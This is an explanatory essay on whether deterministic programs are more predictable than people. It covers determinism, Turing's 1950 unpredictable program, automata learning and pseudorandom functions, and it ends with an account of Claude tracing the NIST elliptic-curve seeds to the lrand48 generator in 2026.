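# Are computer programs more predictable than people, and can a more powerful program reverse-engineer any other?

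## What the claim says and what it means to predict something

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out step by step. Many people draw from this fact a conclusion about machines and human beings, and the argument, which has no known author, runs roughly as follows. A computer only follows its program. Another program, if it is powerful enough, can in principle work out any such program. People are therefore harder to predict than machines. Put this way it sounds like a single thought, but it contains three claims:

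1. It is possible to predict whatever a deterministic program does.
2. A more powerful program can reverse-engineer a deterministic program, meaning that it can work out how the program produces its behaviour.
3. People are less predictable than programs.

A program is deterministic if its code, starting state and input together determine its output. "More powerful" is less precise because it can mean more computing time, more memory or more knowledge, and a predictor may have plenty of one but lack another.

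Either claim can fail without the other. Prediction does not require reverse engineering, since an engineer can predict a program's output by running a second copy, with no idea of how it works. A programmer may also understand every line of a short program and still have no way to learn its result except to run it for longer than anyone can wait. The claim about people is a comparison, so even if every program were perfectly predictable, testing the claim would still require measuring how far people fall short of that.

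### Determined and predictable

Much of the first claim's appeal comes from confusing "determined" with "predictable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* calls the world deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with natural law, fixes how they go from then on. Determinism is therefore a property of the world, whereas prediction is an activity that takes information and work. Pierre-Simon Laplace linked the two by imagining an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could analyse them all, so that nothing would be uncertain to it. *Causal Determinism* concludes that for humans and other finite predictors, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all". Chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones, can be deterministic and still be unpredictable for any reasonable finite predictor,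 while parts of an indeterministic world could be highly predictable.

A much smaller system has the same gap. In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, the physicist Mark Hadley describes a fairground automaton that pours a cup of tea whenever someone inserts a coin, then either drinks it or leaves it on the table. It drinks if a lever inside a closed box is up, and leaves the tea if the lever is down. One cog flips the lever at every turn. A second cog, running at a seventh of the speed, also flips it at every seventh turn, so on those turns the two flips cancel and the lever stays where it was. If the lever starts in the down position, the sequence is drink, leave, drink, leave, drink, leave, leave, and then it repeats.

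Nothing here is random, but a visitor who feeds in coins for a few minutes will see the cup go up every other time, with occasional exceptions that have no visible cause. Hadley points out that predicting the next act requires both the design and the internal state. An engineer with only the design can say that one act in seven will repeat the act before it, but not which one. The engineer can work out the state from the last seven acts, which contain six steps from one act to the next. If one of those steps is a repeat, it shows the position of the slow cog, and if none is, the next act must be a repeat.

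Hadley overstates a little when he calls the closed box unpredictable, since a patient visitor who kept notes would find the seven-turn cycle. But prediction quickly gets harder as the mechanism becomes more complex. By his count, ten cogs with ten different gear ratios have ten billion internal states. If a cog moved the lever once in 999,983 turns, the movement would look almost spontaneous. He also imagines a wheel whose teeth are present or missing according to a table of random numbers. The resulting acts have all the statistical marks of randomness, although whoever cut the wheel determined them all in advance.

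### The five parts of a prediction

Whether something is predictable depends on who is predicting it and on what terms. The engineer who built the automaton predicts it perfectly, while the visitor predicts it badly. A prediction has five parts: the target, which is the system whose behaviour someone wants to predict; the predictor, which is the person or system that tries; the predictor's access to the target; the time allowed; and the required accuracy.

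Access matters most in what follows. With black-box access, the predictor has only the target's inputs and outputs, like the visitor with the coins. With code access, it has the target's full instructions, whether or not it understands them. Code access need not include the target's present state, and the tea automaton shows that the state can matter just as much as the instructions. Time covers how long the predictor may watch, how long it may compute and how far ahead it must predict. For accuracy, we can require the predictor to get every act right, most acts right, or only the odds right.

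In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines prediction carefully, because a loose definition would allow absurd successes. For example, someone could predict a person very reliably by shooting her and forecasting that she will go on lying on the ground. His definition therefore specifies how the predictor may intervene, which of the target's inputs it may monitor and which behaviours it must forecast. After watching for some time t, the predictor must state a rule that turns future inputs into probabilities for the target's behaviour. With probability at least 1 − δ, those probabilities must be within a distance ε of the true ones. Aaronson calls a class of systems "mechanistic" if, for every ε and δ above zero, some predictor eventually meets this standard. Digital computers qualify, provided that the predictor may read their memory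 and disks and monitor their input ports. Aaronson considers it an open scientific question whether people qualify.

A simpler formal version applies to sequences of zeros and ones. Macleod, Pokrovskii and Rachinskii (2009), in *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability*, fix a class of predictors, each of which guesses the next digit from the earlier ones, and ask how well the best member of the class does in the long run:

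I(a; F) = lim (m → ∞) lim sup (n → ∞) min (f in F_m) [wrong guesses by f in the first n digits of a] / n

Here a is the sequence and F is the class of predictors, built up in ever larger stages F₁, F₂ and so on. A value of zero means that F contains predictors with error rates as close to zero as one likes. The value depends on both the sequence and the class. For the binary digits of pi, it is zero if F contains every computable predictor, because one of them calculates pi. A finite-state machine, which has a fixed amount of memory, keeps making mistakes on these digits.

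How well the tea automaton can be predicted also depends on the class of predictor. A predictor that can only repeat one fixed guess does best by choosing the more common act, which is right four times in seven, or 57%. A predictor that remembers the last act and guesses the opposite is right six times in seven, or 86%. A predictor that has the rule of the two cogs and room to remember seven acts makes no further mistakes. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which deals with forecasting whether an AI system's output will be correct or safe, adds a resource limit to the same idea. It defines unpredictability as the smallest expected error that any predictor can achieve with a given amount of computing, memory, time and data.

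### Replay

The claim that deterministic programs are predictable is true in one basic sense. If an exact copy of a program starts in the same state and receives the same input, it must produce the same output, because nothing differs between the two runs. Replay means predicting a program's output by running such a copy.

Programmers rely on this determinism to find bugs. The debugging tool rr records a group of running programs on Linux so that a programmer can replay a failure exactly as it happened. According to the rr project, the tool captures every input the programs receive from the kernel, the core of the operating system, along with the very few processor effects that are not deterministic. The replay then reproduces the contents of memory and of the processor's registers. O'Callahan, one of rr's developers, told Communications of the ACM that a deterministic processor given the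 same inputs will do the same thing again, so the tool can hopefully avoid monitoring what the processor does.

Replay requires no understanding. A craftsman who copied every cog of the tea automaton in its present position could predict the next drink without counting the teeth. Someone could likewise predict software that nobody can read by running a copy of it in the same state. So even an unbroken run of correct predictions is no evidence that the predictor has reverse-engineered anything.

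However, a copy reliably matches the original program only if both have the same code, state and input, and neither uses an outside source of randomness. If the program reads the clock, a copy started a moment later will get a different value. Hadley describes a version of his automaton that acts on whether a fast internal clock shows an odd or an even number of nanoseconds when the coin drops, so a replica would need its coin at the same nanosecond. If a program draws on radioactive decay, its copy will draw different values, and a predictor can at best give the correct odds.

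A recording tool can store the inputs of a finished run, but someone predicting a future run must either know its inputs in advance or settle for a conditional answer of the form "given this input, that output". The copy also has to finish before the original, so it needs a head start or a faster machine. "More powerful" here means faster, and replay offers no way to learn the result with much less work than running the program. Nobody yet has the equivalent of an exact copy of a person, and whether physics permits one is disputed.

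### Better than a constant guess

Suppose someone turns left at nine corners out of ten. A predictor that always answers "left" is right 90% of the time, and building it takes only a tally of past turns. That 90% is the baseline, the accuracy reached by always guessing the most common outcome. A predictor that is right at 92% of the corners makes a fifth fewer errors than the constant guess. When a choice is evenly split, a predictor that is right 60% of the time also makes a fifth fewer errors than the constant guess, despite its much lower accuracy. For a choice between two options, the baseline is never below one half, which is why the error measure of Macleod and colleagues never exceeds one half.

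*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) includes the baseline in its definition. It measures how much extra information reduces the lowest uncertainty about an outcome that a given family of predictors can achieve. A habit of turning left therefore adds nothing to the score, which is above zero only if extra information, such as the name of the street or the time of day, improves the predictions.

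Comparisons between people and programs can easily mislead without this correction. A predictor may score higher on people than on a program only because the people have a strong habit and the program's outputs are evenly split. A very high score can also be worthless. For the cog that moves its lever once in 999,983 turns, always guessing "no move" is right more than 99.999% of the time but misses every move, which is the event anyone would want to foresee.

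A forecaster who gives odds can answer "fifty-fifty" to every yes-or-no question, and no single outcome will refute the forecast. Aaronson says the forecaster must convince sceptics that no better forecast was possible with the permitted access. Sometimes an uncertain forecast is the best possible. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, for which even the ideal forecast of 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.21.

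### What "in principle" can hide

The informal argument depends on the phrase "in principle", which may mean with complete information, with unlimited time, or both. Laplace's intellect had both. Aaronson allows his predictor any technology that the laws of physics permit, and he concedes that his definition sets no time limit, so a predictor that had to watch a person for 10¹⁰⁰ years would still qualify. The budgeted definition in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* has the same feature if the budget is removed. If the class of predictors contains every computable function, a deterministic system has zero unpredictability, but finding the perfect predictor would be intractable in practice.

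These words matter most to the claim about reverse engineering, because one mathematical recipe comes close to vindicating it. In the version Aaronson sketches, the predictor starts with every possible program and gives each a weight that halves with every additional bit of length. As the target's outputs arrive, the predictor shifts weight towards the programs that fit them. Suppose a deterministic program of L bits produces the outputs. Then, for any fixed margin, the probability the predictor gives the correct next digit falls short of 1 by more than that margin only a limited number of times, and the limit grows in proportion to L. The predictor needs only black-box access to the target. But no computer can carry out the recipe exactly, and the guarantee concerns the long run, so the mistakes may all come in the period that matters.

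A limit on computing time can reverse the result. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short starting value, the seed, into a long string of digits that look random. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the standard that cryptographers use, which is that no predictor whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the seed's length can guess the next digit more than negligibly better than chance. The existence of such generators is a conjecture, though much of cryptography depends on it. Even if the generator's rule is public, the digits look like coin tosses to any such predictor without the seed, while a modest computer that has the seed can reproduce them all. Some other programs are easier to predict with limited computing time. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple fixed rule, recurring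 shapes form and move in regular ways, and Finzi and colleagues argue that a predictor too weak to simulate every cell can learn to follow the shapes instead.

In five of the nine cases below, the target is a program or machine: Turing's 1950 challenge to predict a program from its replies, the 2026 recovery of the generator behind a set of cryptographic constants, compiled and deliberately scrambled software, tiny programs that resist prediction, and a machine that does the opposite of what anyone predicts. The other four cover contests between guessing programs, the prediction of people in games and daily life, the copying of programs and brains, and the prediction of language models.

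## Turing's 1950 challenge to predict a program from its replies

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing described a small program he had set up on the University of Manchester's computer. The program used 1,000 units of storage and, given a sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to a new number, and he suggested that even a thousand years would be too short. If he was right, even a more powerful program could not reverse-engineer this one from its inputs and replies alone.

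### The argument behind the program

The program appears in Turing's answer to what he calls the argument from informality of behaviour. That argument starts from the observation that nobody can write down rules for what a person should do in every conceivable situation. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault may light both together. Stopping is perhaps safest, but it may cause some further difficulty later. Turing agrees with this but objects to the next step: if each man had a definite set of rules for regulating his life, he would be no better than a machine; there are no such rules; so men cannot be machines. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a man without such rules might still be a machine of some other kind.

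Turing suspects that the argument confuses rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts, such as "stop if you see red lights", that a person can be conscious of and act on. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature applied to a human body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. If the argument is about laws of behaviour, it becomes logically valid, since Turing accepts that anything governed by such laws is some sort of machine, and that any such machine is governed by such laws. But the premise that there are no such laws is then hard to support, because only scientific observation could find them, and no observer could ever say that the search has gone on long enough to rule them out.

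The Manchester program strengthens this last point. If people could be sure of finding laws of behaviour wherever they exist, they should be able to watch a machine for a reasonable time and learn enough to predict it. Turing's program certainly had laws, because he had written them. If observers could not find them in a thousand years, then failing to find laws in the behaviour of a machine or a person does not prove that there are none. This leaves open whether people do follow such laws, and whether they are easier or harder to predict than the program.

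Turing had used the idea a year earlier, at a philosophy seminar in Manchester on 27 October 1949. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued that a machine is "fully specifiable, while a mind is not". According to the notes of the meeting, which Jack Copeland later edited under the title *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that nobody could work out which program was running even in "quite a simple machine". Somebody later asked for clarification, but the notes record no answer.

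An argument now known as "Turing's Wager" holds that because the brain's calculations are far more complicated than those of Turing's program, working them out must take well over a thousand years. Copeland and Proudfoot (2023), in *Turing's Wager?*, found no such argument anywhere in Turing's writings, and they point out that it is invalid. The program may have been a cipher, which its designer would have deliberately made hard to work out, and a much more complicated system might take less time to work out. The same objection applies to the argument that people are harder to predict than programs because they are more complicated.

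This is consistent with the claim that deterministic programs are predictable to someone who has the code and the state. Earlier in the same article, Turing writes that it is always possible to predict all of a machine's future states from its initial state and inputs. He considers this more practical than Laplace's prediction of the universe, because small errors do not grow in a machine that moves in distinct steps. The Manchester program was therefore predictable to its author. But Turing warns that an outside observer cannot normally even tell whether a machine contains a random element, because a machine that based its choices on the digits of pi would look much the same.

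### What a thousand years of replies would contain

A thousand years is about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ seconds, so at two seconds per reply an observer could collect about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ replies. There are 10¹⁶ possible sixteen-digit inputs, counting those that begin with zeros, so the observer would have seen the replies to fewer than two in every million.

This rules out only the crudest method, compiling a complete table, and leaves cleverer ones open. If the program had simply doubled its input, three or four replies would have revealed the rule. Turing's confidence must have come from the way the program scrambled its numbers, which he does not discuss.

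Copeland and Proudfoot read "figures" as binary digits. There are only 65,536 sixteen-digit binary numbers, so an observer could try them all in about 36 hours. If the program always gave the same reply to the same number, the observer would then know every reply. The binary reading therefore makes sense only if the reply also depended on an internal state that changed from one input to the next.

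Their candidate for the program, which has such a state, is a simulation of a cipher machine with rotating wheels, possibly a version of the one that British codebreakers named Tunny, which the German army used for its highest-level messages. Turing had invented the first systematic method of breaking Tunny in 1942. After the war he was a consultant for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and he and his colleague Max Newman had the engineers build special facilities for cryptology into the Manchester computer. An earlier version of the paper, *Turing's Mystery Machine* (2019), also made the connection with GCHQ.

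Tunny worked on letters in a code of five binary digits. In the ten-wheel version that Copeland and Proudfoot have in mind, the wheels form two groups of five. Each wheel contributes one digit at a time and has a ring of pins that an operator can set to 1 or 0. The machine adds the two groups' digits together, then adds the result to the incoming letter, with 1 + 1 = 0 in both additions. Every wheel then moves on by one pin. Their lengths range from 23 to 59 pins, and because no two lengths share a factor, the wheels all return to their starting positions only after 7.1 × 10¹⁵ steps, or about 450 million years at two seconds a step.

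The proposal loosely fits the few numbers available. Most instructions on the Manchester computer took 1.8 milliseconds, so two seconds allowed for about a thousand. The pin settings need 403 binary digits. Copeland and Proudfoot take a "unit of storage" to be a line of 40 binary digits in the fast electronic store, which would give the program 40,000 digits and plenty of room. However, Turing measures storage in single binary digits elsewhere in the article, and by his figures the machine's eight electronic tubes held only 10,240 in total. A program of 40,000 digits would also have needed the slower magnetic tracks. If he meant 1,000 binary digits, the pin settings would still have fitted, but would have left only about 600 digits for the instructions.

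A more serious difficulty is that Turing's observer knows the input behind every output and can choose it, an advantage that wartime codebreakers seldom had. If the observer enters nothing but zeros, the ten-wheel machine returns the digits of its own wheels. The first of these comes from a wheel with 41 pins and a wheel with 43. Call it k(t) at step t. Adding k(t) to k(t − 41) cancels the first wheel, which is back at the same pin. Adding the corresponding pair from 43 steps earlier cancels the second wheel too, and what remains is a rule for prediction:

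k(t) = k(t − 41) + k(t − 43) + k(t − 84)

After 84 replies, which take less than three minutes, an observer who knew the design could predict the first digit of every later reply. The other four digits need even fewer replies. An observer who did not know the wheel lengths could test every pair of lengths up to 60 against a few hundred replies. Copeland and Proudfoot think that the ten-wheel machine might have lasted Turing's thousand years, but they assume that codebreaking stayed as it was in 1949 and that nobody made security errors. They also allow that Turing may have modified the design. If his confidence was justified, he must have either modified it considerably or used something else. The declassified record contains only two brief mentions, from 1949 and 1950, so nobody can now test the program.

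### Learning a machine from outside

Mathematicians later asked how much an observer can learn about a machine in general by giving it inputs and observing its outputs. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore studied finite automata, or finite-state machines, in which the present state and the next input determine the next state. He proved that if there is no limit on the number of states, no finite experiment can single out one machine, because a larger machine could behave identically throughout the experiment and differently afterwards. If the observer knows such a limit, and the machine can get from any state to any other, a finite experiment is enough, though it may be extremely long.

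A combination lock shows why. Suppose the combination has 40 binary digits, any wrong digit returns the lock to its starting state, and a lamp lights only after all 40 correct digits. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², possible combinations, and each digit entered completes at most one new run of 40, so in the worst case the observer must enter about that many digits to light the lamp. At two seconds a digit, this takes some 70,000 years, even though the machine has just 41 states. Yet, as with the cog that moved its lever once in 999,983 turns, a constant guess of "no light" will almost never be wrong. Turing's claim about his program was stronger, because he thought an observer could not predict any of its replies to new numbers.

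Dana Angluin found in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) that the difficulty disappears if the learner can put two types of question to a teacher. In her method, as described in the lecture notes *DFA learning*, the learner uses a membership query to ask how the machine responds to a particular string of inputs. With an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete hypothesis about the machine, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, a string on which the hypothesis fails. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

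Turing's article describes a machine small enough to try this on. A wheel with three positions clicks round by one position a second unless a lever holds it, and a lamp lights in the third position. The learner first finds that the lamp is off at the start, after one click and after one hold, and so guesses that the machine has a single state with the lamp always off. The teacher answers that two clicks light the lamp. The start and the position after one click must therefore be different states, because one more click lights the lamp only from the latter. The position with the lamp on is a third state. With a few more membership queries, the learner finds that a third click leads back to a state that behaves like the start and that holding the lever changes nothing. The learner proposes a machine with three states, and the teacher confirms it.

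With the combination lock, the teacher's first counterexample would be the combination. Someone facing a sealed box has no such teacher. Random tests can stand in for one, but they would practically never open the lock, so the observer's hypothesis would be right on almost every random input but wrong on the combination. Angluin's learner also has to restart the machine before each membership query, though Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later found a way to avoid this.

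Even a teacher would be of little use with Turing's program. The number of questions is polynomial in the number of states, so it is small only when there are few states. Turing puts the Manchester machine's number of states at about 2 to the power of 165,000. A program confined to 1,000 binary digits could still have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹.

E. Mark Gold, in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), set the learner an easier standard. Data arrive forever, the learner makes a new guess after each item, and it succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. It need not know when it has reached that point. Suppose the target is on a list of programs that all finish on every input. The learner can always guess the first program on the list that fits the data so far. The target will always fit, and if the data eventually cover every input, they will rule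 out each wrong program ahead of it.

Turing's program belongs to such a list, because it is short and replies within two seconds. So in Gold's sense another program can work it out, or at least find a program with the same behaviour. But the list may have 10³⁰¹ entries, and there is no guaranteed date by which the guess becomes right. The method also does not extend to all programs that always finish, because no procedure can list exactly those programs. Gold proved that no single learner succeeds with every one of them.

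### Functions designed to be unpredictable

Turing gave no reason why his program should resist analysis. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave one for programs of the same outward form in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986). A pseudorandom function is a public recipe F that uses a secret key k to turn each input x into an output F_k(x). The observer may choose each input after seeing the earlier replies. F is pseudorandom if no observer with polynomial computing time can distinguish F_k, except by a negligible margin, from a box that answers every new input with fresh coin tosses. No such observer can therefore predict the reply to a new input noticeably better than chance, because a run of successful predictions would distinguish F_k from the coin-tossing box.

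The construction needs only a pseudorandom generator G that stretches n binary digits into 2n. Write G₀ for the left half of its output and G₁ for the right half. The key is the root of a tree. Applying G to the key gives two values, one for each branch, applying G to each of those gives four, and so on for n levels. The input serves as directions through the tree, with 0 for left and 1 for right. For the input 101 the program applies G to the key and keeps the right half, applies G to that and keeps the left half, then applies G once more and keeps the right half:

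F_k(101) = G₁(G₀(G₁(k)))

For an input of 128 digits, the program applies G 128 times and never computes the rest of the tree. The full tree has 2¹²⁸ leaves, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

To prove that this is secure, Goldreich and colleagues compare the real tree with a series of altered trees. In the first altered tree, coin tosses replace the values on the top level below the key. In the next, they replace the values on the second level, and so on down to the leaves, at which point the box is a truly random function. If an observer asking q questions can tell the real tree from the last one with an advantage of ε, then at least one of the n steps between them must contribute an advantage of ε/n or more. The two trees at that step differ only in whether G or coin tosses produced one level of values, and q questions reach at most q places on that level. Anyone could therefore use this observer to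 tell a single output of G from coin tosses with an advantage of at least ε/(nq). If G is a good generator, nobody can do that efficiently, so the observer cannot exist.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989), extended this kind of result to much more ordinary programs, for an observer who sees random examples and cannot choose the inputs. One of their arguments uses RSA, a cipher in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An observer can encrypt any number of random messages, and pair each encrypted message with one digit of the original. A method that learned from these examples to predict the digit for new messages, even slightly better than a coin toss, would break the cipher. Kearns and Valiant showed that logical formulas and finite automata of moderate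 size can do enough of the decryption for the argument to apply to them. So if the cipher is secure, no efficient method can learn all such automata from random examples. This is consistent with Angluin's result, because learning finite automata is easy when the learner can ask about any string, as Angluin's can, but probably intractable when it sees only random examples.

### What unlimited computing power would change

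A predictor with unlimited computing time could easily meet Turing's challenge. Suppose a program like his used a public algorithm with a secret key of 128 binary digits and gave replies of sixteen decimal digits. A wrong key would have about one chance in 10¹⁶ of producing any given reply, so after three replies the expected number of wrong keys that still fit would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Six seconds of replies would therefore nearly always be enough to identify the key, and the predictor could find it by trying every possible key.

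Even the recipe need not be public. Suppose that the predictor knows only that the target is one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs that fit into 1,000 binary digits, and that it always gives the same reply to the same number. A program that differs from the target on more than 1% of inputs agrees with it on m random trials with a probability of at most 0.99ᵐ. The chance that any such program survives all m trials is therefore at most

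2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.99ᵐ

After 71,000 trials, which take about 39 hours, this probability is far below one in a million. The predictor could then pick any program that fitted the replies and expect to be right on at least 99% of all inputs, so it would need far less than a thousand years of observation.

The obstacle is the time the search would take. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10¹³ years to try all 2¹²⁸, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Making the machine a million times faster would help as much as shortening the key by 20 binary digits, which the target's designer could easily add back. A large quantum computer could use Lov Grover's search method, which needs roughly the square root of the number of trials, but a 256-digit key would bring that number back to about 2¹²⁸. If "more powerful" means any realistic advantage in speed, a more powerful program could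 not find the key in a practical amount of time unless a shortcut exists.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. Johan Håstad and colleagues showed in 1999 that they exist if and only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. A proof that they exist would also settle whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in computer science. If P equals NP, a computer can efficiently find any solution it can efficiently check, including a key that fits a set of replies. Finzi and colleagues still described the existence of pseudorandom generators as a conjecture in 2026. People believe it largely because decades of attacks on the best candidates have failed, and engineers generally use fast ciphers such as AES, whose security has not been proved from a simpler assumption. Plenty of generators in everyday use were much weaker, and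 outsiders have broken many of them. Even a strong function gives no protection if an observer can read the key in the code.

If the conjecture is false, the informal argument is much closer to correct. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed in 1990 that without one-way functions, an efficient predictor could use the past output of any efficient process to predict what comes next, in typical cases with very nearly the right probabilities.

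## How the seeds of the NIST curves were traced to their program in 2026

A weak generator of this kind produced some famous numbers in a US cryptographic standard, and for more than 25 years nobody outside the government could tell. In October 2026 an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked out which generator it was and the second at which someone had started it. Claude had only a handful of published outputs to work from. It had no access to the original program and, unlike Turing's observer, could not query it.

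### Where the suspicion came from

The numbers belong to elliptic-curve cryptography. In *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, Cook (2026) gives the equation of the curves in question:

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

Here p is a large prime number, and "mod p" means taking the remainder after division by p. A computer can quickly add a point on the curve to itself an enormous number of times. Finding the number of additions from the result is so hard that this number can serve as a private key. In 2000 the US standards institute NIST published five such curves, named P-192, P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521 after the length of p in binary digits. Their main use is in ECDSA, a widely used method for signing data.

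For nearly all values of b, no practical attack was known, but someone who knew of a rare weak type of curve could have chosen b to produce one. NIST's procedure was supposed to prevent this by using a hash function, SHA-1, to derive b from a seed of 160 binary digits. SHA-1 scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work back from a chosen result to an input. The method is public, so anyone can check that b follows from the seed.

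However, the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which did not explain them. If the NSA knew of a weak type of curve, it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve of that type. The NSA had put a backdoor, a hidden weakness for its own use, into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. According to Cook, concern about the curves grew after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents.

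The best available explanation came from Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who recalled making the seeds in 1997 by hashing an English sentence, something like "Jerry deserves a raise." His computer had since been replaced, and none of the sentences he tried produced the seeds. He died in 2023. That October the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered $12,288 for the missing sentences, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity. He addressed the offer to password crackers, who are experts at guessing phrases and hashing them quickly.

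### The pattern in the digits

An Anthropic employee gave Claude the problem without mentioning the joke, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the model looked for code from the late 1990s that could have left a mathematical trace in the seeds. In less than half an hour it found lrand48, an old random number function that comes with the programming language C.

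This function and its sibling drand48 share a generator whose hidden state X is a number of 48 binary digits. Each call replaces the state by the rule

X(n+1) = (25,214,903,917 × X(n) + 11) mod 2⁴⁸

Generators that multiply, add and keep the remainder are called linear congruential generators. They are fast and their output looks random enough for a game or a simulation, but they were not designed to produce secret values. The function lrand48 returns only the top 31 bits of the state, so when a program stores the result in the usual 32-bit block, the first bit is always zero.

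*Claude retrouve l'origine des seeds des courbes NIST utilisées par ECDSA* (Human Coders News, 2026) reports that Claude found its clue in the high-order digits. Some of the seeds that Valsorda printed with his offer show this sort of pattern. The same standard contains a second family of curves, and the seeds of four of them, B-233, B-283, B-409 and B-571, each split into five blocks of 32 binary digits. All twenty blocks begin with a zero, which would happen about once in a million times with random digits.

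Anyone can test the suspicion on the seed of B-571. Its first three blocks, written as decimal numbers, are 715,151,607, 974,009,259 and 1,214,975,841. If the first is an output of lrand48, it contains 31 of the state's 48 bits, leaving 131,072 possibilities for the other 17. Only one of these, 129,609, produces the second block at the next step, and the step after that produces the third. Three random blocks would pass both tests about once in 35 trillion attempts.

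### Recovering the state and running it backwards

The seeds of the five P curves lack this pattern. The P-256 seed, for example, begins with a one. For these curves, the program took one byte, or eight binary digits, from each state and joined twenty bytes to make each seed. Each byte reveals less, but twenty bytes provide 160 digits of evidence about a state that is only 48 digits long.

A toy generator with two decimal digits shows how to recover a state from such fragments. Its rule is X(n+1) = (21 × X(n) + 7) mod 100, and it outputs only the tens digit. To start it, a program reads one digit from a clock, puts it in the tens place and always puts an 8 in the units place. If the clock digit is 3, the first steps are:

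- 21 × 38 + 7 = 805, so the state becomes 05 and the output is 0.
- 21 × 5 + 7 = 112, so the state becomes 12 and the output is 1.
- 21 × 12 + 7 = 259, so the state becomes 59 and the output is 5.

The next two states are 46 and 73, with outputs 4 and 7. Suppose the program's owner throws away the first two outputs and publishes only 5, 4, 7. An observer who suspects the rule knows that the 5 came from a state in the fifties. Only 54 and 59 lead to a state in the forties, and only 59 then leads to one in the seventies. So the state was 59, and the observer can predict every later output.

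The observer can also run the generator backwards by subtracting 7 and multiplying by 81. This undoes the rule because 81 × 21 = 1,701, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 100. From 59 the generator goes back to 12, then 05, then 38. Because 38 ends in 8, it is the starting number, and the clock digit was 3.

Trying every state of the real generator that fits the first byte would take about a trillion trials. According to Human Coders News, Claude used a faster method, a lattice reduction algorithm named LLL. The known bytes turn the update rule into linear equations. The unknowns are the hidden remainders of the states, which are all small compared with 2⁴⁸, and LLL is good at finding small solutions to such equations.

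Claude then ran the generator backwards to find its starting state. The C function srand48, which starts the generator, puts a number chosen by the programmer into the upper 32 binary digits of the state and always puts 13,070 into the lower 16. The 13,070 serves the same purpose as the 8 in the toy version. The lower 16 digits go through all 65,536 possible values before any repeats, and the first byte of the P-256 seed came 36,821 steps after the start, so the first state Claude reached with 13,070 in those digits was the starting state.

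Its upper part is 871,696,354. Computers commonly count time in seconds from the beginning of 1970, and this number corresponds to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, so somebody had used the clock to start the generator.

Running the generator forwards from there regenerates the P-256 seed as the 1,842nd group of twenty bytes. The program had tested each group in turn and rejected those that did not give a suitable curve. Antipov reports that the recovered states reproduce all 160 bits of each seed, which makes a coincidence practically impossible. The generator has only 2⁴⁸ states, so the chance that any of them would produce a given random seed is at most one in 5 × 10³³.

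### Why the search was feasible

There are 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible twenty-byte seeds, but only about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds in 1997 and 1998. Someone who had guessed the program and the period could have searched for the published seeds without the algebra, by starting the generator from each of those seconds. The longest run, for P-224, needed 7,026 candidates. Generating that many for every second, at about twenty steps per candidate, would take about 9 × 10¹² steps, or two and a half hours at a billion steps a second. The slower computers of 2000 might have needed days or weeks.

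A program that was more powerful only in being faster would not have helped earlier searchers, because they were hashing sentences to find one that did not exist. Nearly all the difficulty was in thinking of lrand48, since anyone who thinks of it can confirm it with the B-571 seed in at most 131,072 trials. Cook plays down the achievement by saying that the search needed a lot of brute force and some cleverness in thinking of possibilities to check, which seems to get the proportions wrong. Claude's advantage was its knowledge of old software, and perhaps also that nobody had told it about the joke.

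### Valsorda's check and the missing rule

The Anthropic team claimed the bounty on 15 October 2026 and gave the money to the non-profit organisation behind Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Valsorda did not have to take its word for the result. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes how he wrote the procedure again in another programming language, Go, and obtained the published seeds:

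| Curve | Starting value | Clock time (UTC) | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 863966734 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th |
| P-521 | 871002724 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th |
| P-256 | 871696354 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd |
| P-384 | 872952608 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th |
| P-224 | 891607927 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th |

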